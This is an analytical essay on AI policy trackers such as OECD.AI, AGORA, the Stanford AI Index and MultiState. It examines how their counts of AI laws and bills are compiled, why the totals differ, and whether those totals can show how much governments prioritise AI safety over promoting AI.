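# What counting AI policy documents can and cannot reveal about government safety priorities

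## What are AI policy trackers, and what would it mean to measure a priority?

An AI policy tracker is a maintained inventory of government documents on artificial intelligence, such as laws, bills, regulations, national strategies, funding programmes and standards. Each entry usually lists a country, a date, a document type and some subject labels. Totals of these entries appear in charts, think-tank articles and political speeches as evidence of how much governments care about AI. Some readers also take them as evidence of how much governments care about making AI safe compared with helping it grow. Whether the totals can support that inference depends on how they are produced and on what it means for a government to care about something.

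The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has kept an AI policy tracker since 2019. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* says the current version covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, and recommends it to policymakers for spotting global trends and comparing their initiatives with others'. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosts AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which holds more than 1,000 laws, regulations and standards, with summaries and thematic tags. CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool* lists researchers, practitioners and policymakers among AGORA's users. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index,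 an annual collection of statistics. Its chapter *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts the AI laws that G20 countries have passed, using records from another tracker, Digital Policy Alert.

Law and lobbying firms keep trackers too. White & Case's *AI Watch* serves international businesses that face different rules in each country. MultiState, which follows American state legislatures for hundreds of clients, uses that work to publish a list of AI bills.

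Most of these inventories exist to help people find documents. A broad definition of "AI-related" suits a lawyer looking for every rule that might bind a client, because extra entries do little harm. But when someone uses an inventory to measure something, the breadth of that definition affects the result.

People draw large conclusions from the totals anyway. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* treats the growing number of bills as a sign of policymakers' interest. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) say in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* that the volume shows AI has become a matter of governance as well as technology. When President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser, said that over 1,000 bills "to regulate AI" were going through state legislatures and complained of a "confusing patchwork".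 Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, calls the claim much repeated but disputed. MultiState's own total for 2025 also passes 1,000, but it includes many bills that would not regulate AI, such as bills that set up study committees, budget items that reward AI investment, and "right to compute" bills, which protect the use of computers from government restriction.

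Counting policy documents still has advantages. It takes little effort because the documents are already public, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) provides the text, summaries and metadata of the whole Georgetown archive in a single download. A sceptic can repeat the count, or change one rule and count again, which nobody can do with a minister's private ranking of problems. Entries are also dated, so a tracker can show when a government first did anything about AI. Most disagreements over definitions don't affect that date, which is the same whether the first law counts as one entry or five. The date does depend on which documents the tracker collects. As Jones observes in *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (2023), governments often begin with a national strategy or an ethics policy and legislate later, so a tracker of laws alone will date their first move too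 late.

### Four meanings of "priority"

Saying a government prioritizes AI safety can mean four things. Attention is how much of its limited agenda the government gives to the issue, including hearings, debates and ministers' time. Stance is the direction a policy takes, such as tightening or loosening the rules. Commitment is the money, staff and legal force behind the policy. Effect is what the policy changes.

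In a hypothetical country, parliament passes a Frontier AI Safety Act that requires developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities before release and file the results with a new inspectorate. Parliament spends four months on the bill and holds a dozen hearings, and the prime minister mentions it in three speeches. Attention is high, and the stance is clear because the act gives developers a new duty.

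When the budget comes out, the inspectorate gets two officials on loan from another ministry and no power to fine anyone, so commitment is close to zero. Effect is zero too, because every developer in the country was already running such tests and the only change is that they now email the results to the ministry. A tracker records the act as one entry with a safety label, just as it would if the inspectorate had 300 staff and could pull a model off the market.

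Now suppose that a paragraph deep in a later finance bill funds those 300 inspectors. Hardly anyone debates it, and a tracker that searches bill titles for "artificial intelligence" misses it. The government has made a large commitment that received almost no attention.

A third vote can distort the count in another way. If parliament postpones the act's main duty by two years, the postponement is itself a law about AI safety, so the total goes up even though the rules loosen. The total doesn't show whether a law tightens or loosens the rules. Stanford HAI records a similar delay in 2025, when Colorado pushed back the compliance dates of its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. The co-chairs of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* noted that governments acted on AI that year "but not in the same direction".

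Of the four, a count of documents comes closest to measuring attention, because drafting and passing a document takes up space on the agenda, but it is still a rough measure. Stanford HAI measures attention in the US Congress by the number of witnesses at AI-related hearings, which is closer to a measure of time spent than the number of laws is. Effect is the hardest to judge from a list of documents, because that means working out what would have happened without the policy.

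### Safety compared with what?

A safety measure is a policy meant to reduce harm from AI systems. A promotion measure is a policy meant to increase the development, supply or use of AI. Both definitions depend on a policy's purpose, so a safety law that fails is still a safety measure. The US Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, is a safety measure. Japan's act on AI research, development and use is a promotion measure. South Korea's framework act is both, and its title refers to the development of AI and the creation of "a foundation for trust".

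Advanced-AI safety is a narrower category of policy, aimed at severe harm from the most capable systems. It includes California's SB 53, which makes large developers disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, but not the Take It Down Act. A chart of "AI safety laws" that counts both kinds can rise steeply even in a country that has done nothing about the most capable systems.

A priority is also a ranking, so a count of safety documents means little by itself. If a government's safety documents double while its documents promoting AI triple, safety has declined relative to promotion, although a chart of safety documents alone would show growth.

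A ranking of priorities has to be over something scarce, such as legislative time or public money. Time or money spent on testing models is not available for data centres or hospitals. But a ministry can publish ten sets of voluntary guidelines in a year and give up almost nothing to do it. Enacted laws fall in between, because each one takes some legislative time, though one may need an afternoon and another three years.

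AI safety and AI promotion do not always compete. A government can subsidise AI companies on condition that they test their models, and White & Case reads most jurisdictions as trying to encourage innovation and guard against harm together. A government's ranking of the two becomes visible when it cannot have both, for instance when a legislature has time for only one of two bills before the session ends, or when the budget shrinks and one programme must be cut.

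### From a concept to a score

Political scientists had the same difficulty measuring ideas such as democracy long before anyone counted AI laws. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, separate four levels. The background concept is everything that people may mean by a word. The systematized concept is the one meaning a researcher selects and defines. An indicator is a procedure for scoring cases on that concept, and the scores are its results. Researchers also work back up the levels, since an implausible score can prompt them to repair the indicator or sharpen the definition.

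For AI, the background concept is a government's priority on safety, with all four senses mixed together. A researcher might narrow this to the share of the legislature's agenda that goes to safety measures. The indicator could then be safety laws as a proportion of all laws passed in a year, and a country that passed 3 safety laws out of 150 would score 2 per cent.

In this scheme, scores are valid if they capture the systematized concept. Adcock and Collier separate arguments about a concept from arguments about its measurement. Suppose one analyst says that the invented country prioritises safety because it passed an act, and another denies it because the inspectorate has no staff. They may agree on every fact, but the first means attention and the second means commitment, so a better count won't settle their disagreement. Looking back on this work, Adcock still holds that no choice of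 concept is right or wrong in itself, and that researchers should justify theirs by what they want to find out. Validity therefore belongs to a claim rather than a tracker, since the same total can be a fair measure of when legislatures took up AI but a bad measure of how hard they regulate it.

An indicator can fail by omitting relevant things or by including irrelevant ones. A total of laws omits spending and guidance. MultiState's total includes bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition, which suits its clients but makes the total harder to use for studying advanced AI. The same score can also mean different things in different places. The United Kingdom has so far chosen not to legislate broadly and has told its existing regulators to apply five AI principles, each in its own field. A count of AI statutes misses that approach, whatever the regulators do.

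A measure is reliable if different coders, or the same coder on two occasions, give a document the same label. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, Stanford HAI's count of US state laws includes a bill only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Any two people, or a short script, will get the same result from that rule, but the result will not show whether the bill has anything to do with safety.

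Low reliability inflates the counts of small categories even when the errors are random, and advanced-AI safety is likely to be a small category. Suppose that 10 documents out of 100 really are safety measures and that coders get one label in ten wrong, at random. They will miss about one of the 10 and wrongly add about nine of the other 90, for a total of 18, nearly double the true count. Adcock and Collier note that some methodologists accept that scores with random errors can still be right on average, but that is too optimistic for a yes-or-no label on a rare subject.

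### From a priority to a number in a chart

A published number has often passed through several organisations. The figures in Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) started as records in Digital Policy Alert, went into Stanford's AI Index, and from there to Our World in Data. These steps come at the end of a longer process that starts inside a government. Careful work at one stage does not make up for failure at another, so even perfect labelling cannot correct for a document that nobody collected.

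1. A government acts on its priority, or fails to. Ministers may sign a declaration on a subject they hardly think about, because signing is cheap. They may also pursue something they care about a great deal through existing regulators or private pressure on companies.
2. The action leaves a public document. Statutes do; classified programmes and staffing decisions often don't. Federal countries also generate more paper for the same level of concern, since the United States has fifty state legislatures writing bills on top of Congress.
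3. Someone finds the document and adds it to the tracker. What goes missing depends on the languages, websites and search terms that the collectors use.
4. The tracker's rules fix the unit of analysis, which is the thing it counts as one. Our World in Data's chart counts a law once however many AI provisions it contains. In AGORA, as Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration* explains, one document may be a whole law or just an AI-focused part of a longer text. The same statute could therefore add one to one total and several to another.
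5. A person or a program labels the entry according to a coding scheme, the written categories and rules for the job. The categories may not fit a law with two purposes, or two coders may read the same rule differently.
6. An analyst adds up the entries and picks a chart. A cumulative line can never fall, even if a legislature repeals half of what it passed. A chart of safety laws with no promotion laws beside it shows no ranking.
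7. A reader decides what the number means. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data both caution that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones, and both put the caution in the text around the chart. A speech or a headline has room for the number but seldom for the caution, and the audience can easily take a rough sign of attention for proof of commitment or effect.

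## How does a policy get into a tracker?

A law, a laboratory's funding or a set of guidelines appears in a tracker only after someone finds the document and decides that it belongs there. The OECD leaves much of that work to government officials, who report their own governments' policies. Stanford HAI takes its count of laws across countries from Digital Policy Alert, a monitoring project that uses software to scan legislatures' websites. At AGORA, people review each candidate document and accept or reject it. Each method misses some policies and includes others that don't belong, and the methods don't all miss the same ones.

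### Governments that report their own policies

Each country in the OECD's database has a national contact point, an official who supplies information about the country's AI policies. OECD analysts also add and edit entries. The database has a wide scope and includes an entry for itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), which describes the contents as policies and initiatives "related to AI governance across borders and sectors". A contact point added that entry in July 2025 and an OECD analyst updated it in December, but the overview field still reads "To be determined".

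Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University checked an earlier version of the database for *Building Trust in AI* (2023), a study from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. She and a research assistant compared the entries on the site as of 25 August 2022 with what governments had published at home. They found 814 entries from 61 countries and the European Union. Thirty were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780. Of these, 174 were strategies, 134 were funded programmes, 82 were new government bodies and 56 were laws or regulations. Using the total as a measure of regulation would therefore have overstated the number of laws and regulations by a factor of about 14.

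Some entries had little to do with AI. Portugal listed Simplex, a scheme to simplify administrative procedures, and Aaronson saw no mention of AI in it. South Africa listed a study of the ethics of genetics. Others were older than the technology they were listed as governing. Italy's supercomputing centre had a start date of 1969, the year the consortium behind it was founded. Belgium listed a nanoelectronics research centre that opened in 1984, and Australia a grant scheme from 1991. Aaronson attributes this to governments adapting old programmes to AI, and a supercomputing centre may well be a real part of a country's AI policy today. But a chart of entries by start date would show Italy making AI policy in 1969.

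Missing entries were harder to see. Joint programmes often appeared under only one of the partners. Denmark listed a declaration on AI in the Nordic-Baltic region, which gave it one more entry than its neighbours for a text they shared. Germany listed its research cooperation with France, and only Argentina and Egypt listed their part in UNESCO's work on an agreement about ethical AI. Many other countries took part in such efforts but did not report them. OECD staff told Aaronson that contact points may not have complete or current information from all the agencies that work on AI, and that some report everything while others report less.

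The European Union had the most entries, with 58, followed by the United States with 55 and the United Kingdom with 50. Most of the other governments near the top are strong in AI research, but Colombia and Turkey also ranked near the top, and China did not. Russia had reported nothing.

A country's total is roughly the number of its AI policies multiplied by the share that its contact point reports. A government with 100 policies and an overworked official who files 30 of them will rank below one with 35 policies and a keen official who files 33. Growth in a single country's total is a safer guide to its policy effort if the share reported stays about the same, but a new official or an easier form can change that share quickly. Comparing safety with promotion also requires the official to report both kinds of policy at the same rate. Someone in an economics ministry may know about every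 start-up fund but never hear of the labour inspectorate's guidance on hiring software.

Aaronson argues that what officials choose to list reveals what their governments think is important. That would follow if contact points chose from a full list of their government's policies. According to the OECD, they may not have one, so an omission may mean only that nobody told them about the policy.

Her most quoted finding concerns evaluation, meaning a systematic check on whether a programme met its objectives. Governments had marked 48 entries as evaluated but gave no link for 27 of them. Of the 21 links they did give, eight led to reports that evaluated nothing, three led to error pages, and only four led to a finished evaluation with a clear method. Those four make up about half of one per cent of the 814 entries. Even that share overstates how often AI policies were evaluated, because only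 one of the four, on Canada's national AI strategy, dealt with a policy made for AI. The others covered a Canadian genomics organisation, a Danish innovation fund and Norway's data protection authority, which officials had assessed in 2011.

The OECD replied that most of the initiatives had begun in 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them, and that it encourages governments to carry out evaluations. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes were decades old. Her examples are somewhat weak, since an evaluation of a research centre from 1984 might not cover AI. The Canadian case is better evidence against the OECD's reply, because the strategy dates from 2017 and its evaluation from 2020, so three years were enough there. However, the figure of four is partly a measure of reporting. It covers only evaluations that officials linked in the database, and governments may have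 carried out others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that its map of national AI strategies records what governments have published and should be read as intent rather than progress.

The database has grown by about 60 per cent since Aaronson's study, from 814 entries to more than 1,300, but the totals don't show how much of that growth is new policy. Armenia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Ukraine and other countries joined after her cut-off date, and at least two of the entries she examined are no longer there. According to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, the OECD will also add initiatives from a project on the EU's coordinated AI plan, and contact points will be able to submit entries directly. Both changes could raise the total in a year when no government did anything new.

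### Software that searches legislatures

Digital Policy Alert searches for policies automatically, so its method doesn't depend on the diligence of officials. According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's 2026 report, a browser agent (an AI system that operates a web browser on its own) searches a fixed list of legislative websites in the G20 countries. It searches in the local language for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm", and saves the addresses of pages that seem to contain legislation. Google's language model Gemini then processes the full text of each page, classifying whether it is AI-relevant legislation and what type of document it is. Texts that score below a set threshold are dropped. From the rest, Gemini extracts details such as the sectors affected, the law's objectives and the bill number, which helps to remove duplicates. Finally, it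 copies out the passages that support its answers so that a person can check them. The Stanford team then reviewed all the included texts by hand.

The hand review can remove laws that don't belong on the list, but it can't recover laws that were missed earlier. If the G20 countries had passed 150 AI laws, and the agent failed to find 25 and Gemini wrongly rejected another 15, the reviewers would receive the remaining 110 along with some false hits. After they deleted the false hits, the list would still be 40 laws short. A law can go missing because its website isn't on the fixed list, it uses none of the search terms, or the model scored it too low. The appendix gives neither the score threshold nor an error rate. The pipeline does keep every address it visited along with the verdict, so the team could estimate how often the model wrongly rejects laws by reading a random sample of the rejected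 pages.

Scope rules exclude much more. Stanford's figure counts only laws enacted by individual countries. The chart of national totals omits the European Union, a G20 member, so the figure includes Argentina's single law but not the EU's AI Act.

Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* covers legislatures, courts and executives in the G20, the EU's member states and Switzerland. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) reports that it covers more than 50 markets. In February 2025 the project added eight African countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, and began recording rules on government access to data. These additions would raise a count of everything in the tracker even if government activity had not changed.

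### People who read and decide

*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) sets out the written rule that AGORA's staff follow: a document belongs if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. "Substantively" excludes texts that mention AI only in passing or in a preamble, such as the findings with which the US Congress often opens a bill. A law on machine learning or algorithmic decisions can qualify even if it never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Laws on self-driving vehicles and synthetic media can also qualify, so the archive's scope is broad for anyone who wants to study the most capable systems. For example, one passage that the team uses to illustrate its labels directs the US Coast Guard to keep assessing unmanned maritime systems.

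The word "directly" generally excludes laws from before the rise of modern machine learning, even when they are broad enough to apply to AI. The team gives the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 as an example. The tracker excludes the act itself but includes a regulation or guidance document that applies it to racially discriminatory AI. If an agency publishes two pages on biased hiring software, the tracker counts those pages as an entry without counting the statute that gives them their force.

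Arnold and colleagues defend this rule on practical grounds: it keeps the archive manageable and concentrates it on policies made in response to recent AI. That is sensible for studying how governments have responded to AI, but it works badly for measuring how much law a developer faces, because a country whose product-safety and discrimination law already covers AI will appear to regulate less than one that passed a new statute with the same requirements. The rule also leaves out some policies that promote AI, since a general research tax credit can fund a lot of AI work without mentioning it. Whether it leaves out more safety policies or more promotion policies probably varies by country, so it can bias a comparison of the two in either direction.

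Before anyone applies the rule, AGORA's screeners look for candidate documents in official sources such as Congress.gov and the Federal Register, other trackers including the OECD's, and informal lists that researchers have compiled on topics such as criminal law, Chinese AI regulation and the governance of frontier models. The archive may therefore miss documents that those sources miss. It may also hold more documents on subjects that researchers have made lists for, such as the governance of frontier models. A larger share of documents on advanced-AI safety could therefore reflect researchers' interest in the subject just as easily as governments' interest. When the archive launched in July 2024, it was especially thorough on US federal laws and regulations from 2020 to 2023, which makes it a poor basis for comparing countries at that date.

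One person decides whether each document gets in and is encouraged to consult colleagues on hard cases. A second person later checks the labels. The team tested how well separate pairs of staff agreed on labels for 21 documents, but the test did not cover the decision to admit a document. Nobody has published how often two screeners would disagree about what "substantively" means. Arnold and colleagues say they hope to move to double screening if they have the capacity.

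A standard method uses the overlap between two trackers to estimate how many policies both miss. Suppose one tracker has 60 of a country's AI policies, another has 50, and 30 appear in both. The first has caught 30 of the second's 50, or 60 per cent. If it has caught the same share of all the country's AI policies, the true total is 100, and 20 are in neither tracker. The method requires the trackers to be independent, but AGORA's screeners consult the OECD's tracker, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small.

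### Why the AI Index total fell by half

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 204 AI laws passed between 2016 and 2024 in 39 of the 114 countries searched. The 2026 edition covers one more year, so its total should be higher, but the national totals in its chart add up to 96, which is 53 per cent lower.

Part of the drop comes from a change in which countries are counted. The 2026 edition kept only the G20, so it left out Portugal (20 laws in the 2025 edition), Belgium (18), Spain (11), Austria (7), the Philippines (6) and Andorra (3). Those six account for 65 of the 108 missing laws.

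The method also changed for the 2025 edition. The team searched the full text of laws for "artificial intelligence" in each country's language, and a passing mention could be enough for a law to be counted. A French law on access to cultural works online was counted because a 2024 amendment allowed the media regulator to use AI, for instance to detect piracy. The effect of the new method can be seen in the nine G20 countries whose totals appear in both editions.

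| Country | 2025 edition (laws from 2016 to 2024) | 2026 edition (laws from 2016 to 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 101 | 88 |

The total for these nine countries fell from 101 to 88, even though the new count covers an extra year. The new count has 11 laws from 2025 across the whole G20, so between 77 and 88 of its laws for these nine countries date from 2024 or earlier, compared with 101 in the old count. Repeals can't explain much of the drop. The 2025 edition left out repealed laws, which could lower a total, but Russia would have had to repeal at least 15 laws in a year.

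Russia is the most striking case. The 2025 edition counts seven Russian AI laws passed in 2024 alone, more than in any other country, but the 2026 edition lists Russia among countries that passed "very few, if any". The old phrase search may have included Russian laws that barely touch AI, or the new software may have failed to find or recognise Russian texts. The published totals fit both explanations, and only a law-by-law comparison of the two lists would settle the question. Japan's count rose from 4 to 10. One of the additions is its 2025 act on AI research and development, and the wider set of search terms may have turned up some of the others.

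The series broke in both the 2025 and 2026 editions. According to a footnote in the 2025 edition, its totals differ from those in earlier reports because the team cut its sample of countries after having trouble getting into some legislative databases. The 2026 edition's footnote says its numbers may differ from the previous year's because the methodology has changed and the charts now cover only the G20. The Our World in Data chart that uses the new figures is titled only as AI-related bills passed since 2016, with the G20 limit in the line below.

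The 40 laws that the 2025 edition reports for 2024 and the 11 that the 2026 edition reports for 2025 do not show that AI lawmaking fell by nearly three-quarters, though a reader who missed the footnotes could easily think so. Comparing years within one edition is much safer because the same search covered every year, provided that the websites hold old laws as completely as new ones. Comparing countries within one edition is less reliable, since legislative websites differ in quality and a search term may work better in one language than in another.

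Some findings hold whichever edition's method is used. Both counts put the United States first. Both also rise from almost nothing in 2016, when the old count had one law worldwide and the new one had none in the G20.

Stanford HAI's count of American state laws, by contrast, used much the same phrase search in both editions, and the earlier totals plus the new laws equal the later totals. California had 42 laws by the end of 2024 and added 20 in 2025, for a total of 62. New York added 10 to go from 8 to 18, and Texas added 12 to go from 5 to 17. The search seems to miss any laws it misses in the same way each year, so the growth in the count is still informative.

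The Stanford team could repair the global series by running the old and new methods on the same countries and years and publishing both results. A single conversion factor would not work, because the new method cut Russia's total to a quarter of its old value and multiplied Japan's by two and a half.

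## Why do counts of US state AI laws differ so much?

Published counts of the AI laws that US states enacted in 2025 range from fewer than a dozen to 219. They differ mainly because their compilers disagree about which laws to include. The compilers also stop counting on different dates and don't all define "enacted" the same way. Foreign languages and inaccessible websites, which distort counts across countries, explain little of the difference, because every state publishes its bills in English.

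### The rules behind the totals

Counts of state AI laws differ partly because they cover different laws and periods. MultiState's total is probably the best known, and its scope is broad because its clients want that. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* covers the whole year, while its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) stops on 21 November, when seven states were still in session. Stanford HAI counts laws it finds by searching for the phrase "artificial intelligence". New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts laws on data centres separately from laws on AI, and its director reports the figures in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab builds a database from legislative records and aims to include everything. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America,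 an advocacy group, uses that database. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves the legislatures themselves, keeps another broad list.

Other organisations mainly want to know what companies will have to do. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, counted bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, updates to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education. They kept bills on government use of AI if those bills were likely to bind the companies selling it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has a stricter rule. According to Winters and Weiland, it lists only bills that apply generally to private organisations, which leaves out rules for a single industry.

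Two more counts fall in between. In *How different states are approaching AI*, Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025) analysed a list from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and warned that tracking organisations use different criteria. The Transparency Coalition (2025), which also tracks state AI bills, published its own tally in October.

| Tracker | Counted up to | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
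|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | 11 August 2025 | 1,065 | 219 |
| New York University | end of 2025 | – | 159 |
| Stanford HAI | end of 2025 | – | 150 |
| MultiState, final tally | end of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| MultiState, earlier tally | 21 November 2025 | 1,136 | 136 |
| NCSL | 2025 sessions | 1,033 | – |
| Transparency Coalition | late October 2025 | nearly 600 | 73 |
| Brookings | 27 June 2025 | 260 | 22 |
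| Future of Privacy Forum | October 2025 | 210 | 11, plus 9 awaiting a governor |
| IAPP | July 2025 | 56 | 6 |

The counting rule alone can change the total substantially. Brookings counted 22 enacted measures on 27 June 2025, and New York University counted 121 AI laws on 1 July, a difference too large for four days of lawmaking to explain.

The year-end totals of 144, 150 and 159 are close, but the lists behind them may not contain the same laws. MultiState's list includes a California law and a New York law that restrict pricing algorithms, which Stanford's search would miss unless their text includes the words "artificial intelligence". Vanderbilt's 219 is harder to explain because it is the highest count even though counting stopped in August. A database that includes everything probably contains more budgets and other large bills that touch on AI. Legislatures have to pass budgets,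 so these would raise the count of enacted laws.

The cut-off date can reverse a finding. Winters and Weiland disputed the claim that California and New York dominate state AI policy, and their August data supported them. California ranked 12th in laws signed, and 62 per cent of the laws came from states that Trump won in 2024. But California's governor signs most of the state's bills in September and October, and by the end of the year California led Stanford's count with 20 laws. Gluck and colleagues saw the same swing in their list, where Republicans had sponsored close to 75 per cent of the enacted measures before California's wave of bills and about 41 per cent after it.

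"Enacted" is also ambiguous. Gluck and colleagues count any bill that has passed both chambers as enacted, even if the governor has not yet signed it, which is how they reach a success rate of around 9 per cent. Eight of their nine unsigned bills were from California, and only five of those eight appear on MultiState's November list of laws that put duties on companies.

That list has 26 laws, but it includes only seven of the 11 signed laws on the Future of Privacy Forum's list, although both lists are meant to show companies what they must now do. A company lawyer who relied on either list alone would miss several laws. One of the missing four is Connecticut's SB 1295, which amends a privacy law. As Gluck and colleagues describe it, companies that use personal data in automated decisions must assess the impact and give people rights of access and review. Those duties are heavier than some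 in laws that MultiState does list, such as an Oregon law that bars nonhumans from using a nurse's title. MultiState may have classed the Connecticut law as a privacy law rather than an AI law.

### From 1,208 bills to two laws on advanced AI

MultiState's figures are the easiest to follow from introduction to enactment because it sorts enacted laws by who must comply with them. MultiState defines a developer as one who builds AI systems and a deployer as one who uses them in its business.

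| Stage, 2025 | Number | Share of bills introduced |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced | 1,208 | 100% |
| Enacted | 144 | 12% |
| Put duties on private developers or deployers | 28 | 2.3% |
| Put duties on developers | at least 11 | 0.9% |
| Aimed at severe harm from the most capable models | 2 | 0.2% |

Most of the drop comes at the first step, from bills introduced to laws passed, and has little to do with AI. MultiState estimates that fewer than 15 per cent of all state bills become law on average. The 12 per cent figure for AI bills is also slightly too low, because in New York and several other states two matching bills often go through the two chambers to produce one law. MultiState counts each New York pair as two bills when introduced and as one law when passed.

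The second step removes 116 laws. Of these, 67 concern deepfakes, and most of them punish or allow lawsuits against the person who makes or shares the images. Another 22 bind only public bodies. A California law makes police agencies disclose when AI wrote a report. The remaining 27 contain no mandates. One in Mississippi sets up a task force to study AI, and one in Connecticut allows tests of self-driving vehicles.

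The third step is to separate laws that bind AI developers from those that bind only deployers. Of the 26 laws named in the November list, 16 bind only deployers, such as health insurers, food delivery platforms and public utilities. The other ten bind developers, sometimes along with deployers. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December, brings that to at least 11. Not all of these laws impose much. California's AB 316, for example, only stops defendants from arguing in court that an AI system caused the harm on its own. Among them, only RAISE and California's SB 53 deal with the safety of advanced AI.

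The share of laws that are about safety therefore depends almost entirely on how safety is defined. Under the narrow definition, it is 2 of 144, or 1 per cent. Adding deepfake laws, which are also meant to reduce harm from AI, raises it to 48 per cent. Including the other laws that put duties on companies, which mostly protect patients, children or consumers, raises it to about two-thirds. Some of the remaining third promotes AI, since MultiState's list can include budget items that fund it, but MultiState doesn't publish a separate total for promotion measures.

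The bills that failed cover a similar mix of topics. The Future of Privacy Forum's list of 210 has about a dozen bills on AI safety, a category that covers safety testing, published safety protocols and whistleblower protection, and six or seven on frontier models (the most advanced ones). Government use and task forces together make up more than a fifth of its chart. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) sorted NCSL's bills by theme and also found that government's own use of AI was the most common, with 223 bills, compared with 113 on consumer protection.

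The Florida team found 64 bills on biometrics and deepfakes, fewer than the number of deepfake laws that MultiState says the states enacted. Dividing MultiState's count of laws by the Florida team's count of bills would give a success rate above 100 per cent. The Florida team probably put many bills on sexual images of children under its separate child safety theme, which had 72 bills.

### What Adler found in the "1,000 bills"

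In spring 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, as part of the budget bill known as the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Supporters of the clause repeatedly cited a figure of more than 1,000 state AI bills. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, suspected that the figure lumped very different things together. In the online forum post *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, Adler asked how many of the bills were distinct, how closely they concerned AI, how hard they would be to comply with, and how many had passed. Someone replied with a list of about 200 state measures that the clause might override, but it didn't answer those questions, so Adler did the analysis.

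Adler (2025), in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*, examined the bills directly and reviewed other people's analyses. Adler found that roughly 40 per cent of the bills were not really about AI. Of the rest, roughly 90 per cent put no specific requirements on AI developers, and some of those would even help the AI industry. Adler adds that about 80 per cent of state bills on any subject never become law.

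The 90 per cent applies only to the bills that are really about AI. Out of 1,000 bills, 600 are about AI, and 60 of those put requirements on developers. Applying the 90 per cent to all 1,000 bills would give 100 developer bills instead of 60. If a fifth of the 60 pass, 12 become law, close to the ten or eleven on MultiState's list for the whole year.

It would also be a mistake to conclude that the other 90 per cent regulate nothing. A rule for hospitals, employers or insurers that use AI puts no requirement on a developer, so it falls in that group even if it is strict. The Future of Privacy Forum tested NCSL's list in a way that catches such rules. It found that 295 bills put an obligation on industry and 685 did not, so about 30 per cent would bind some company, compared with the 6 per cent that would bind a developer on Adler's figures. (The two groups add up to 980, although the list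 has 1,033 bills, and the published tables don't account for the other 53.)

The 40 per cent is the least certain of Adler's figures. Readers can disagree about whether a bill that makes it a crime to share a sexual deepfake is about AI or about sexual abuse, and a large share of the bills are of that kind. Adler's estimate for the most advanced systems depends less on such choices. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 proposed bills a year mattered for frontier AI development. The Future of Privacy Forum's two categories for safety and frontier models contain about 20 bills in total, which is consistent with that estimate.

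Adler did not determine how many of the bills are distinct. Legislators often copy bills from other states, so counting only distinct bills could shrink the total further. Researchers at Brown University and the ACLU (2026) used software to compare 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, and this method could help find copies.

### The total in the fight over federal preemption

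According to Stanford HAI's timeline, the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have overridden state law, from the budget bill on 1 July 2025. A week later, the law firm Goodwin's client note *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) said the ban would have halted "more than 1,000 AI regulatory bills". That can't be right, because there is no reason a ban on regulating AI would stop a bill that funds AI courses or sets up a study committee. The list of about 200 measures that the forum's readers sent to Adler is a better guide to what the ban would have affected.

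Others used the same number more carefully. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in September, cites the figure of more than 1,000 but says that only "some" of the proposals would impose significant costs on companies in other states. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, objected that New York's RAISE bill would make AI companies undergo a yearly outside inspection, and added that this was one bill out of 1,000. The article's objection would hold even if only a handful of states passed similar bills with different inspectors and standards.

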